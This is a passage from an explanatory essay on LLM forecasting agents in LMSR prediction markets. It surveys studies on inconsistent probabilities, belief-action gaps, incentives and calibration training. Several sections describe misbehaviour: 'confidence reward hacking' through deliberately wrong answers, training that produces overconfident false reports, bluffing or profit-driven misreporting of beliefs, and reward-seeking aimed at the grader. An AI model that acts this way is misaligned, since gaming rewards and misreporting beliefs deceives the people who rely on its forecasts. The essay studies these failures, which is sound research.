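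For small variations, the expected loss is roughly

b × variance / [2p(1 − p)].

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* measured a standard deviation of 0.041. With that much variation, an agent with a central belief of 0.7 would lose only about 40 cents per trade. The same variation costs more near certainty. An agent with a central belief of 0.95 that reports 0.909 or 0.991 at random expects to lose about $2.90 per trade.

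Averaging several answers before trading reduces the loss. The expected logarithmic score of a report r is

0.7 ln r + 0.3 ln(1 − r),

plus a constant and multiplied by b. This function is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards everywhere. The score of the average report is therefore higher than the average score of the separate reports, unless the reports are all the same. In the example, averaging two independent answers cuts the expected loss from 2.5 dollars to 1.2, and averaging four cuts it to about 60 cents.

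The same argument holds when the answers are wrong on average, but averaging then removes only part of the loss. Suppose the right probability is 0.7 and the model writes 0.7 or 0.9 with equal probability. Trading on a single answer costs 7.7 dollars on average. The mean of a great many answers is 0.8, so trading on it costs 2.8 dollars, and further runs cannot reduce that loss.

Averaging had limited effects in practice too. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search, its Brier score improved by 6.6%. Averaging up to five runs did little to improve the consistency of Andrews and Sarkar's model, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five. Using several agents does not necessarily help either. If ten agents were each wrong 44% of the time and erred independently, they would be all right or all wrong on only about one question in 300. Begin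 and colleagues' ten agents were all right or all wrong far more often than independent errors would produce.

### Contradictions that guarantee someone a profit

Random variation costs an agent money on average, but contradictory answers to linked questions can cost it money whatever happens. Suppose one LMSR market is on whether an event will happen and another is on whether it will not, both with b = 100 and a starting price of 0.5. An agent that gives each a probability of 0.6 and moves both prices there loses money whether or not the event happens.

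A second trader can then move both prices back to 0.5 by buying 40.5 No shares in each market, at a total cost of 36.5 dollars. Exactly one of the two questions will resolve to No, so the trader will receive 40.5 dollars either way.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Second trader, first market | −18.2 | 22.3 |
| Second trader, second market | 22.3 | −18.2 |
| Second trader's total | 4.1 | 4.1 |
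| Agent's total | −4.1 | −4.1 |

The second trader doesn't need an opinion about the event. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees someone a loss. A set of probabilities allows a Dutch book if and only if it breaks the laws of probability.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used this kind of profit to measure inconsistency in models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview. If a model gives probability u to an event and v to its negation, the largest sure profit in two LMSR markets is

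−2b ln[√(u(1 − v)) + √((1 − u)v)].

The formula gives the 4.1 dollars above. Paleka and colleagues checked ten logical rules and found that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that Paleka and colleagues found substantial violations even in models using extended reasoning, and that later training on forecasting outcomes reduced such violations.

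More recent models still give contradictory answers when linked questions come in separate conversations. These answers are from Gemini 2.5 Pro, in tests by Filbry and colleagues. The last column shows the guaranteed profit available if an agent moved two LMSR markets with b = 100 to the stated probabilities.

| Linked questions | Answers | Sure profit |
|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election / a non-Democrat wins | 50% / 55% | $0.25 |
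| China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026 / it does not | 35% / 88% | $7.91 |
| An India-Pakistan conflict causes at least 1,000 deaths before 2027 / the toll reaches four figures | 3% / 10% | $2.19 |
| Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026 / at least 75% | 60% / 80% | $4.93 |

The Donbass answers are inconsistent because Russia cannot control 75% of the region without also controlling 70%. Filbry and colleagues tested three models on 30 sets of questions related by negation, rewording or thresholds like these. For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half the sets contained a violation. They counted any deviation as a violation, so the 25-cent contradiction in the table counts as much as the $7.91 one.

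Yuan and colleagues found that the probabilities their GPT-5.1 forecaster gave for an event and its negation had a sum that differed from 100% by a root-mean-square average of 22 percentage points. On questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, the figure was 28 points. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so a few of them may account for much of this.

Models also differ greatly in how consistent their probabilities are. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 linked events for each stock and calculated the sure profit per dollar staked from betting against the answers at fixed odds. It averaged 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. This profit also measures how far the answers were from being consistent. On average, making them consistent required changing each answer by at most 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, but by up to 20 points for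 Mistral. Yet the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so two agents can forecast almost equally well even if one is far easier to exploit.

The contradictions mostly disappear when a model answers the linked questions together. When Filbry and colleagues asked them in a single conversation, they found violations in 10% of the sets for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Andrews and Sarkar got nearly consistent answers from GPT-OSS-120B by asking about all 14 events at once. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a set of beliefs that persists across conversations.

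On this reading, it may make more sense to attribute a belief to a conversation than to a model. But consistency within a conversation can be superficial. A model that has just written 50% for a Democratic win can answer the opposite question by subtracting 50 from 100, though it might have given the Democrats 45% in a new conversation.

### Honest reports without a settled belief

If an agent puts the chance of a blockade at 35% in one conversation and the chance of no blockade at 88% in another, it has not necessarily misreported its beliefs. A report is dishonest only if it differs from what the agent believes, and each number may be the best estimate the model could form from its prompt.

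A model given the prompt x arrives at a probability p(x), and given a reworded prompt x′ it may arrive at a different probability p(x′). A strictly proper scoring rule favours reporting p(x) in the first case and p(x′) in the second, but the proof that the rule is strictly proper gives no reason to treat either number as the agent's real belief. Over many questions, trading profits may show a developer which wording produces better forecasts, but they cannot help an agent that sees only one prompt.

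If an agent's forecasts change when its prompt mentions a financial stake, the cause may be instability rather than strategy. When Andrews and Sarkar added a note that the user had invested 10% of their savings in the company, the model's answers became less consistent. But the note about coffee also made them less consistent, and it gave no reason to misreport the stock's prospects. A test for strategic reporting therefore needs irrelevant changes to the prompt as a comparison, and it should check whether the answers move in the direction that would benefit the agent or its owner.

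Owners can also use this instability to influence the price without asking an agent to lie. Suppose an owner profits from a high price in a market on the India-Pakistan death toll. The owner could try several wordings and give Gemini 2.5 Pro the one that produces 10% instead of 3%. The agent would then trade honestly on its 10% estimate, and an auditor who compared its stated belief with its trade would find no mismatch.

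## Do LLM agents bet in line with the probabilities they state?

An LMSR pays an agent based on where its order moves the price, regardless of the probability the agent stated beforehand. If an agent says an event is 70% likely and then sells at 50 cents, only the sale affects the price. Researchers call this mismatch a belief-action gap, meaning that the agent's action is not the best one given its belief. They look for such gaps by getting a belief and a decision about the same case and checking whether the decision fits the belief.

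### A test that does not assume a goal

Yamin and colleagues gave models short descriptions of patients. In one conversation, a model stated the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. Because the conversations were separate, the model could not choose an action to match a number it had just written. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children, with 200 cases each and five repetitions.

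A doctor who fears missing a disease will diagnose it at a lower probability than one who fears a false alarm, and nobody knows which of these an LLM resembles. Yamin and colleagues therefore used two checks that work whatever value the model places on each kind of error:

- Sufficiency: once the stated probability is known, the decision should give no further information about whether the patient has the condition.
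- Monotonicity: as the stated probability rises, choices should shift towards actions that are better when the condition is present.

The sufficiency check also applies to trading. Suppose an agent says 60% for each of 100 events priced at 60 cents, then buys half of them and sells the other half. If 70% of the events it bought happen and 50% of those it sold do, its trades contain information missing from its stated probabilities.

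All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency check. To measure how large the failures were, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's condition from the stated probability alone, then added the model's decision as a second predictor and recorded how much the squared error fell.

| Model | Average fall in error | Largest fall on one task | Tasks with clear monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
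| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 10% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 22% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 18% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% | 30% | 2 of 4 |

The first three averages are too close to rank, but Llama-4 Scout's stated probabilities clearly left out more. It was also the only model to violate monotonicity, which it did on the fever task. In the other cases without clear monotonicity, the results were compatible with choices that did not change as belief rose.

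An honest model can fail the sufficiency check. For example, a model that rounds both 0.58 and 0.62 to 0.6 will fail if its decisions still depend on the difference. Passing both checks doesn't prove honesty either, because a sophisticated enough agent could misreport its beliefs and choose actions to match.

### Bets at fixed odds

Bets allow a stricter test because the odds determine how probable an event must be for an agent to accept. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offered models bets that win r points if an event happens and lose one point otherwise. An agent that cares only about average points should accept when its probability exceeds 1/(r + 1). With r at 2, 4, 9 and 19, the thresholds are 33%, 20%, 10% and 5%. Accepting one of these bets is like buying a Yes share at a price equal to the threshold.

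Each model answered 16 questions about each case: the four bets, a stated probability, two coarser ratings of likelihood and nine other decisions. The cases came from kidney disease screening, the social deduction game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Smolin and Wilder then estimated a single hidden number for each case to represent the model's belief, and checked how well that number predicted answers they had held back.

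The most capable models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions well. When two cases had different answers, the stated probability usually ranked them correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the best models, it alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Less capable models scored much lower. They also often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described another way. This difference largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder show.

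Ranking cases correctly is a weaker requirement than trading truthfully. An agent that buys only when its belief is at least ten points above the price can rank every case correctly and still miss profitable trades. The bets also had a fixed size, so the agents never had to decide how much to buy.

An earlier study, *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025), found much worse agreement. It asked seven models for their probabilities on 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed each model a market probability and told it to bet part of 100 dollars. In every test condition, each model bet on the side favoured by its earlier probability at most 79% of the time. In many conditions, the GPT models bet against their earlier probabilities in a majority of cases. The models are now old: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini,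 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and three small open-weight models.

Some of these mismatches may come from the experiment's design. In the published example, the prompt for the belief omits the market probability, while the prompt for the bet includes it and asks for a new estimate. The model may therefore have revised its estimate before betting. But if it moved only part of the way to the market probability, it would still favour the same side, so the revision could explain a smaller bet but not a bet on the opposite side.

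Random variation can reverse a bet when the belief is close to the price. Suppose a model's answers vary around its central belief with a standard deviation of four points, roughly what the previous section reported for GPT-5.4. Two independent answers will fall on opposite sides of the price about 19% of the time if the central belief is five points from the price, and about 1% of the time if it is ten points away. But variation alone cannot make a model choose the wrong side in most cases, so the GPT results suggest a systematic cause, such as a habit of favouring one side.

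The probability and the bet may also come from different lines of reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times and asked for several probabilities after each attempt. About half the variation in the probabilities for the same case came from differences between the reasoning attempts. An auditor who asks for a probability in a new conversation may therefore get a different estimate from the one behind the trade. Asking in the same conversation avoids this problem but lets the model adjust its stated probability to fit its trade, or vice versa.

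### Games with a known best move

In a game with stated payoffs, researchers can calculate the best move for any belief about an opponent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) distinguishes two sources of poor play. An observation-belief gap is an error in what the model infers from the game so far. A belief-action gap is a failure to choose the best move given that inference.

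Sobotka and colleagues tested three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b, in three types of game. In the simplest, an opponent repeatedly chooses A or B with fixed but hidden probabilities. The model sees the payoffs and all past moves, then makes its choice. The researchers used a probe to decode the model's estimate of the opponent's probabilities and calculated the best response to that estimate. This response would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's play closed only 34% of the gap between the payoff from choosing randomly and the best possible payoff.

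The probe may not recover the belief that the model acts on. Sobotka and colleagues trained it on the opponent's true probabilities, and a simple predictor that used only past moves did almost as well. But the models also failed to make good use of their own stated beliefs, and that comparison does not involve a probe.

One cause was a preference for the letter A. The models often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best move, but gave B much less when B was best. They still preferred A when the researchers reversed the order of the options. An agent that chooses between "Yes" and "No" could have a similar preference, which swapping the labels would reveal. Such an agent would push prices in the same direction across many unrelated markets.

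In GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the belief-action gap was largely absent in games with two actions but present in games with three. Even the simplest trading agent usually has three actions: buy, sell or hold.

*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) shows why a consistency score needs to be compared with chance. In five small games, including two kinds of poker, three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters (small by current standards) chose a best response to their stated beliefs 39% to 53% of the time. Random play would have done so about 37% of the time. In games where a model's actions responded to the situation at all, Qwen2.5 14B beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral Nemo by 17, but OLMo 2 13B fell four points below it. The belief prompt told the model to assume an opponent that nobody could exploit, whereas the action prompt did not describe the opponent,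 so the two answers may rest on different assumptions.

Reasoning before acting seems to bring an agent's actions closer to its beliefs. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b move through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They decoded the model's belief about its situation and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They measured the gap as the value the model lost by not choosing the best move under that belief. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately to 0.268 after it had reasoned.

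The decoded belief did not become more accurate. The probe identified the model's exact location 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards, so the improvement seems to lie in how the model used its information. But the measurement is indirect, and the inferred values predicted only 29% of moves before reasoning (guessing among four directions would get 25%) and 45% afterwards. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect better estimates of the model's values.

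Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points to see which move the model preferred. In the median case, its preference settled about halfway through. If trading agents behave the same way, a probability they state near the end of their reasoning may partly be a justification for a trade they have already chosen.

### An accurate action for another reason

*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) measures bad beliefs separately from actions that are inconsistent with the model's beliefs. The model played a chess variant in which a player can secretly transfer the king's role to another piece. On every turn, it chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's hidden royal piece was.

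Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, captured 62 pieces that it had given more than a 50% chance of being the royal piece, and was right about one of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in four of eight such captures. In these cases, both models acted in line with their stated beliefs, but the beliefs were poorly calibrated.

Flash-Lite also made 91 captures on turns when it had named at least two possible locations for the royal piece. In 74% of them, it captured a piece on a square it had not named. Capturing an ordinary piece is often a good chess move, so these captures do not necessarily conflict with the model's stated probabilities. In one game, the model gave no probability to a square, captured the piece there for ordinary tactical reasons and won because it happened to be the royal piece.

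The agent's action served a goal that the belief question did not cover. This explanation is less likely to apply in a prediction market, unless the agent can trade again or its owner benefits from the price.

### Beliefs that follow the evidence badly

An agent whose trades match its beliefs will still lose money if it misreads the evidence. In a market, much of that evidence comes from other people's trades, so the agent has to keep revising its beliefs.

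Sobotka and colleagues compared changes in models' beliefs with the changes Bayes' rule required. For decoded beliefs, the correlation between the two fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the repeated games and by the third turn in poker and a hidden-identity game. Llama 3.1 70B's decoded beliefs initially changed by about the right amount but later changed too little. Decoded beliefs were also more accurate than stated ones for four of the five quantities tested, so a stated probability may not reflect everything a model has computed.

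Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, found the opposite error in the same model's stated beliefs. They collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama 3.1 70B in two-player poker. Its beliefs changed three to six times too much, and the changes had almost no correlation (about 0.06) with those the evidence justified. It put the probability that its opponent held one of the worst hands at 17%, when the correct figure was 66%. The two results need not conflict, because they concern different games and this study used stated beliefs rather than decoded ones. Both come from an old model, and newer ones may do better.

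Overreacting to news is expensive in an LMSR. Suppose the price is 0.5, b = 100 and news justifies a move to 0.6. An agent that moves the price to 0.6 expects to make two dollars. One that reacts three times as strongly as it should, moving the price to 0.8, loses 8.5 dollars on average. Its trade is consistent with its belief, so a test for gaps between belief and action would not detect the problem.

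### Turning a probability into an order

To trade truthfully in an LMSR, an agent must choose the right side and the right number of shares. If the price of Yes is r and the agent believes p, the number of Yes shares to buy is

b [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(r/(1 − r))].

This follows from the price formula, in which the log odds of Yes equal (q_Yes − q_No)/b. If the calculated number of Yes shares is negative, the agent should instead buy its absolute value in No shares, at a total cost of b ln(r/p).

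Suppose an agent has 1,000 dollars and believes Yes has a probability of 0.45, while the price is 0.62 and b = 100. The formula gives −69, so the agent should buy 69 No shares, which cost 32 dollars. The table shows the results of various mistakes, with average profits calculated assuming 0.45 is correct.

| Order | New price of Yes | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 69 No shares | 0.45 | $5.91 |
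| Spend $69 on No shares | 0.31 | $1.68 |
| Buy 69 Yes shares | 0.76 | −$16.96 |
| Spend $274 on No shares | 0.04 | −$72 |
| Spend all $1,000 on No shares | Almost 0 | −$397 |

The second order comes from confusing shares with dollars, and the third is on the wrong side. The last two orders would be sensible at fixed odds. If an agent could buy any number of No shares at 38 cents each, it would maximise its average profit by spending everything. The 274-dollar stake comes from the Kelly criterion, which gives the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth at fixed odds. Pal and colleagues used these two rules to calculate the best bets in their study.

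In an LMSR, each purchase raises the price of the next share, so an agent that uses either rule keeps buying long after the shares have become too expensive. A trader maximising expected log wealth would stop near 0.47. A model that has learned about betting mainly from fixed-odds examples could therefore produce a good forecast and a correct formula, yet still move the price almost to zero.

In an LMSR, a natural measure of the error is the expected profit an agent gives up by not moving the price to its stated probability. By this measure, a trade that stops one point short of that probability is a trivial error and one that moves the price to 0.04 is a serious error, whereas a count of bets on the correct side would score them the same. The measure assumes that the agent is risk-neutral and can afford the trade.

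Software can do much of the arithmetic for an agent. Galanis's software, for example, listed how far different orders would move the price. But an agent can still choose the wrong order from the list.

### Good forecasts and bad trades

When Pal and colleagues ranked their seven models using beliefs taken from token probabilities, better-calibrated models tended to bet further from the best bets implied by those beliefs. The correlations were −0.46 for bets meant to maximise average profit and −0.25 for bets based on log wealth. With stated probabilities, both correlations were slightly positive. Seven models are too few to establish a trend in either direction, but the results do not support the idea that a well-calibrated forecaster will automatically bet well.

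*PredictionMarketBench* measures trading profit directly, using recorded prices from four events on Kalshi. It gave each agent 1,000 dollars per event.

| Agent | Contracts traded | Total profit | Profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 2,077 | −$110.62 | −5.3 cents |
| Random trades | 83 | −$5.13 | −6.2 cents |
| Rule based on recent price swings | 714 | $66.68 | 9.3 cents |

The LLM lost 22 times as much as the random trader, but it traded 25 times as many contracts, so it lost slightly less per contract. It had instructions to be conservative and trade only when it saw a clear advantage, so its main failure may have been trading too often. These figures come from four events and a very small, old model, so they are weak evidence of what a current agent would earn.

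*PredictionMarketBench* does not report any stated probabilities, so it is also unclear whether the agent followed its own beliefs. The loss could have come from bad forecasts, from good forecasts that the agent ignored, or from trading costs. Under the fee schedule in the prompt, the fee for an order that executes immediately is highest at a price of 50 cents, where it is 1.75 cents per contract. Fees on 2,077 contracts would come to at most about 36 dollars, a third of the loss.

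A consistent agent on Kalshi should also ignore small differences between its belief and the price, because fees and the gap between buying and selling prices would make trading on them lose money on average. A test that counted every missed trade as a belief-action gap would wrongly include these cases.

### What a mismatch shows

When an agent's trade does not fit its stated probability, the probability may be false, the agent may have a goal other than immediate profit, or it may have worked out the trade incorrectly. Existing studies give the most support to mistakes and habits. A preference for the letter A serves no obvious goal, and the more capable models in Smolin and Wilder's study were more consistent. None of these experiments gave the model an obvious reason to lie about a probability, so they provide little evidence about how often an agent would lie if it could profit from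 doing so.

Poor arithmetic does not explain all the mistakes. Pal and colleagues also asked their models to bet on a fair coin when the market probability of heads was 25% or 75%. GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed the best bet every time, so they could do the calculation when the probability was obvious, yet they often bet against their own beliefs on the Metaculus questions. Gemma 2 9B chose the wrong side of the coin bet in two of four cases, so poor arithmetic is a more plausible explanation for its other mismatches between bet and belief.

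How an agent's bets differ from its stated probability gives some evidence about the cause. An agent that buys on the correct side but stops before the price reaches its stated probability may be risk-averse or short of money. Neither explains why an agent with no existing shares would trade on the wrong side. An agent that already holds many Yes shares, however, may sensibly sell some below its stated probability to reduce its risk. A wrong-side trade could also be a bluff, which is plausible if the agent can trade again after others respond.

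Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They can ask for the probability again after the agent has seen the price to test whether it changed its mind. If the mismatch disappears when software calculates the order from that probability, the agent probably had trouble converting the probability into an order. If the agent trades honestly when it has one turn but sells against its belief when it has two, strategy becomes a more likely explanation, particularly if irrelevant changes to the prompt do not have the same effect.

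The cause of a mismatch also determines whether an organiser should trust the agent's stated probability or its trade. If the agent made an arithmetic mistake, the stated probability is probably a better forecast than the price. If it lied about its probability but traded for profit, its final trade is better evidence of what it believed. A bluff is harder to interpret, because an early trade may misrepresent the agent's belief even when its private statement is true.

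## Does market profit act as an incentive for an LLM?

The one-trade proof assumes that the trader picks a new price to maximise the payment. Economists can usually assume this of people, because people want money for what it buys. An LLM agent that makes 33.6 dollars in an LMSR has nothing to spend it on, and the money goes to its owner. The trade does not change the model's weights, which are set during training, and the next call to the model includes no record of the profit unless the owner's software puts it in the prompt.

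Profit can affect an agent's behaviour in three ways. The prompt can include an instruction to maximise it, a developer can use it (or a similar score) as the reward in training, and an owner can keep the agents that earn money and discard the rest. A model may ignore its instructions but still be influenced by its training, so each effect needs its own evidence.

### Stating the payoff in the prompt

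Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability of a disease, then asked again with a prompt saying the answer would be scored by mean squared error, a proper scoring rule. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the two sets of answers differed about as much as repeated answers to the same prompt. Llama-4 Scout's answers changed much more.

The result for the stronger models could mean that they already give their best estimates, which a proper score gives them no reason to change, or that they ignore payoffs. An experimenter could learn more by stating an improper score. Under the payment in the weather example, a forecaster who believes 70% earns the most by reporting 100%, so a model that moved its answer to 100% would be responding to the payoff. Llama's change is weaker evidence of such a response, because even a remark about coffee can alter a model's probabilities.

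In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking predict whether six other models would answer each of 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. In the control runs, the models were asked to be accurate. In the other runs, each model started with 1,000,000 units of a fictional currency, "LLMCoin", bet between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction at even odds, and was told to maximise its final balance.

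The models were right 81.5% of the time with coins and 79.1% without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.089, with nine runs per condition). The models with coins did worse in the first of the four rounds (75.3% against 79.4%) but better in every later round. If the instruction to make money had directly improved their accuracy, the first round should have shown some improvement. The later gains may have come from extra feedback, since the models with coins received their winnings and losses after each round as well as the correct results.

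The stakes did carry information about accuracy, since predictions with stakes of up to 1,000 coins were right 74% of the time and those with stakes of at least 40,000 were right 99% of the time. But the models bet cautiously, although the goal in the prompt gave them no reason to. At even odds, a model that wanted the highest average balance would have staked the maximum on its surest predictions until its coins ran out, and one coin on each of the others. The models had enough coins to place about 380 maximum stakes in the last round alone, but they placed only 170 stakes of 40,000 coins or more over all four rounds.

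### When people know the rule

Explaining a proper scoring rule can make people less honest, even when they can win real money. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students the probability that a randomly drawn urn would be red rather than blue, then asked them to report it. A student who reported q won eight dollars with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. In theory, paying in chances of a prize removes the effect of risk aversion, as with the lottery tickets described earlier.

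The experimenters told every student that an honest guess gave the best chance of winning. Only some of the students also saw the numbers.

| What students learned about the payoffs | False reports |
|---|---|
| No numbers | 21.7% |
| The chances of winning for each report | 41.5% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% |

Another group learned the numbers gradually from feedback. Their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

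When the true chance was not 50%, students who saw the numbers tended to move their reports towards 50%. The payoffs make this tempting. If the true chance of red is 0.8, a student who reports honestly wins 96% of the time when the urn is red and 36% when it is blue. Reporting 0.7 changes these figures to 91% and 51%, which gives the student much more protection against the unlikely outcome and lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%. Small misreports also reduce expected profit only slightly in an LMSR.

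*Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, compares complex incentive payments with simply asking for beliefs online. The payments did not always produce better data, despite their theoretical advantages.

An LLM cannot enjoy a prize, but because it learned from human writing, a table of payoffs might lead it to hedge as people do. Researchers could run the urn experiment on LLMs almost unchanged, because they would know the correct report in advance.

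### A score as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt and a program gives each one a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make answers with above-average rewards more likely. A proper score suits this process because the program can compute it from the forecast and the outcome, without the true probability. If 70% of the events in a large set of similar questions happen, forecasts of 0.7 will get the highest average reward. Training should therefore make those forecasts more common, even if the model doesn't want the reward or know that it exists.

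*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses the logarithmic score in this way to train a model to state its confidence in an answer it has already given. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train the answer and the confidence together. A model that states confidence q receives

1 − (1 − q)² if its answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

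Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, was 0.37 after training that rewarded only correct answers and 0.03 after training with the combined reward. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combined reward.

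The logarithmic score does not work as a replacement. Suppose a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus the logarithmic score, an honest attempt earns 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence close to zero earns almost 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). They found that it can arise on practical datasets and proved that giving the Brier term more weight than correctness creates the same problem. A model cannot cheat this way when it forecasts outside events, because it does not choose them, but it can when it forecasts its own success, much like the programmer who bet on a late release and then delayed the work.

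*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score to train an agent that searches for news before it forecasts. The agent was the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air, trained on 1,028 Polymarket events with forecasts at several dates for each. On later events, its Brier score, summed over all possible outcomes, improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Most of the improvement seems to have come from how the model turned evidence into probabilities. The trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one when both read the same articles. Other models' scores improved by only 0.01 to 0.02 when they were given the articles the trained agent had found instead of the untrained agent's.

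The trained agent still forecast worse than the crowd. Its average logarithmic score was 0.40 below the crowd's, compared with 0.73 below before training. In LMSR markets with b = 100 that started at the crowd's forecasts, it would have lost about 40 dollars per question by moving the price to its own forecast. Training with a proper score improved its probabilities, but to make money it would also have had to learn from the price.

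### A proper reward can train a false report

A proper score determines which report earns the most on average, but whether training leads a model to that report depends partly on the algorithm. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm, generates a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the results by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The subtraction does not change which forecast the training favours, but the division can.

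Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half of a model's forecasts are 0.6 and half are 0.8. If the event happens, the logarithmic scores are −0.51 and −0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.144. If it does not, they are −0.92 and −1.61, with a standard deviation of 0.347. Dividing by the larger number weakens the lesson from a failed forecast. Ye and colleagues show that, for large groups, the algorithm behaves as if each outcome's probability were proportional to

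p_i/σ_i,

where σ_i is the standard deviation of the scores when outcome i occurs. (They also include a small constant that prevents division by zero.) In the example, the weights are 0.7/0.144 and 0.3/0.347, so training pushes the model towards 0.85 instead of 0.7. Once its forecasts are split between 0.8 and 0.9, the target rises to 0.93.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this runaway effect in practice. In a simulation that allowed forecasts from 1% to 99%, GRPO led to forecasts of 99% for every category of event with a true probability above one half, and 1% for every category below it. They also trained the small model Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene experiments. Its calibration error was 0.29 with GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was 67% with the division and 68% without it, so a developer who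 checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. In an LMSR with b = 100, an agent that moves the price from 0.5 to 0.99 when the right probability is 0.7 expects to lose about 70 dollars.

Ye and colleagues confirmed that removing the division improved their agent's probabilities and left its accuracy about the same. With three or more outcomes, the distortion can also shift probability from one outcome to another, so it does not always produce overconfidence. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examined a reward for varied answers and found that the division moved the end point of training by up to 0.19. Models with nine billion parameters ended training within 0.01 of the predicted points.

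The choice of training questions also matters because developers train on events with known outcomes. If a model remembers an outcome from pretraining, or recognises a question it has already seen in training, its highest-scoring forecast is 0 or 1. Ye and colleagues reduced this risk by using only events from after the model's release.

Good calibration on the training task may also not carry over to new tasks. The calibration error of Damani and colleagues' model rose from 0.03 to an average of 0.21 on six other sets of questions, still below the 0.46 of the model rewarded only for correctness. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trained a similar model with a Brier reward and found a calibration error of 16% on trivia questions like those in its training and 33% on school mathematics. A new prediction market differs even more from the training task, because the agent must place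 an order as well as estimate a probability. Developers can reward the wager itself, one of the repairs discussed later.

### Owners who keep the winners

Like the developer who tested 20 versions of an agent, an owner who keeps only the profitable agents can end up with overconfident ones that got lucky. How likely this is depends on the number of trades.

Suppose two agents trade in separate LMSR markets with b = 100 on the same events. Each event has a 70% chance of happening, and each market starts at 0.5. The honest agent always moves the price to 0.7, and the overconfident agent always moves it to 0.9. The overconfident agent makes 25.1 dollars more than the honest one when an event happens and loses 109.9 dollars more when it does not, so it finishes ahead if more than 81% of the events happen.

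| Number of independent events | Chance that the overconfident agent earns more |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 50 | 4% |

Events that tend to happen together, such as several results in one election, provide less information than the same number of independent events, so the owner would need a longer record. An owner who looks only at profit would also keep a successful bluffer as readily as an accurate forecaster.

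### Reports aimed at the grader

A model trained with a proper score may have learned either to report its probabilities or to produce whatever it thinks the grader (the program that assigns the reward) will score highly. Both lead to the same reports as long as the grader uses a proper score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

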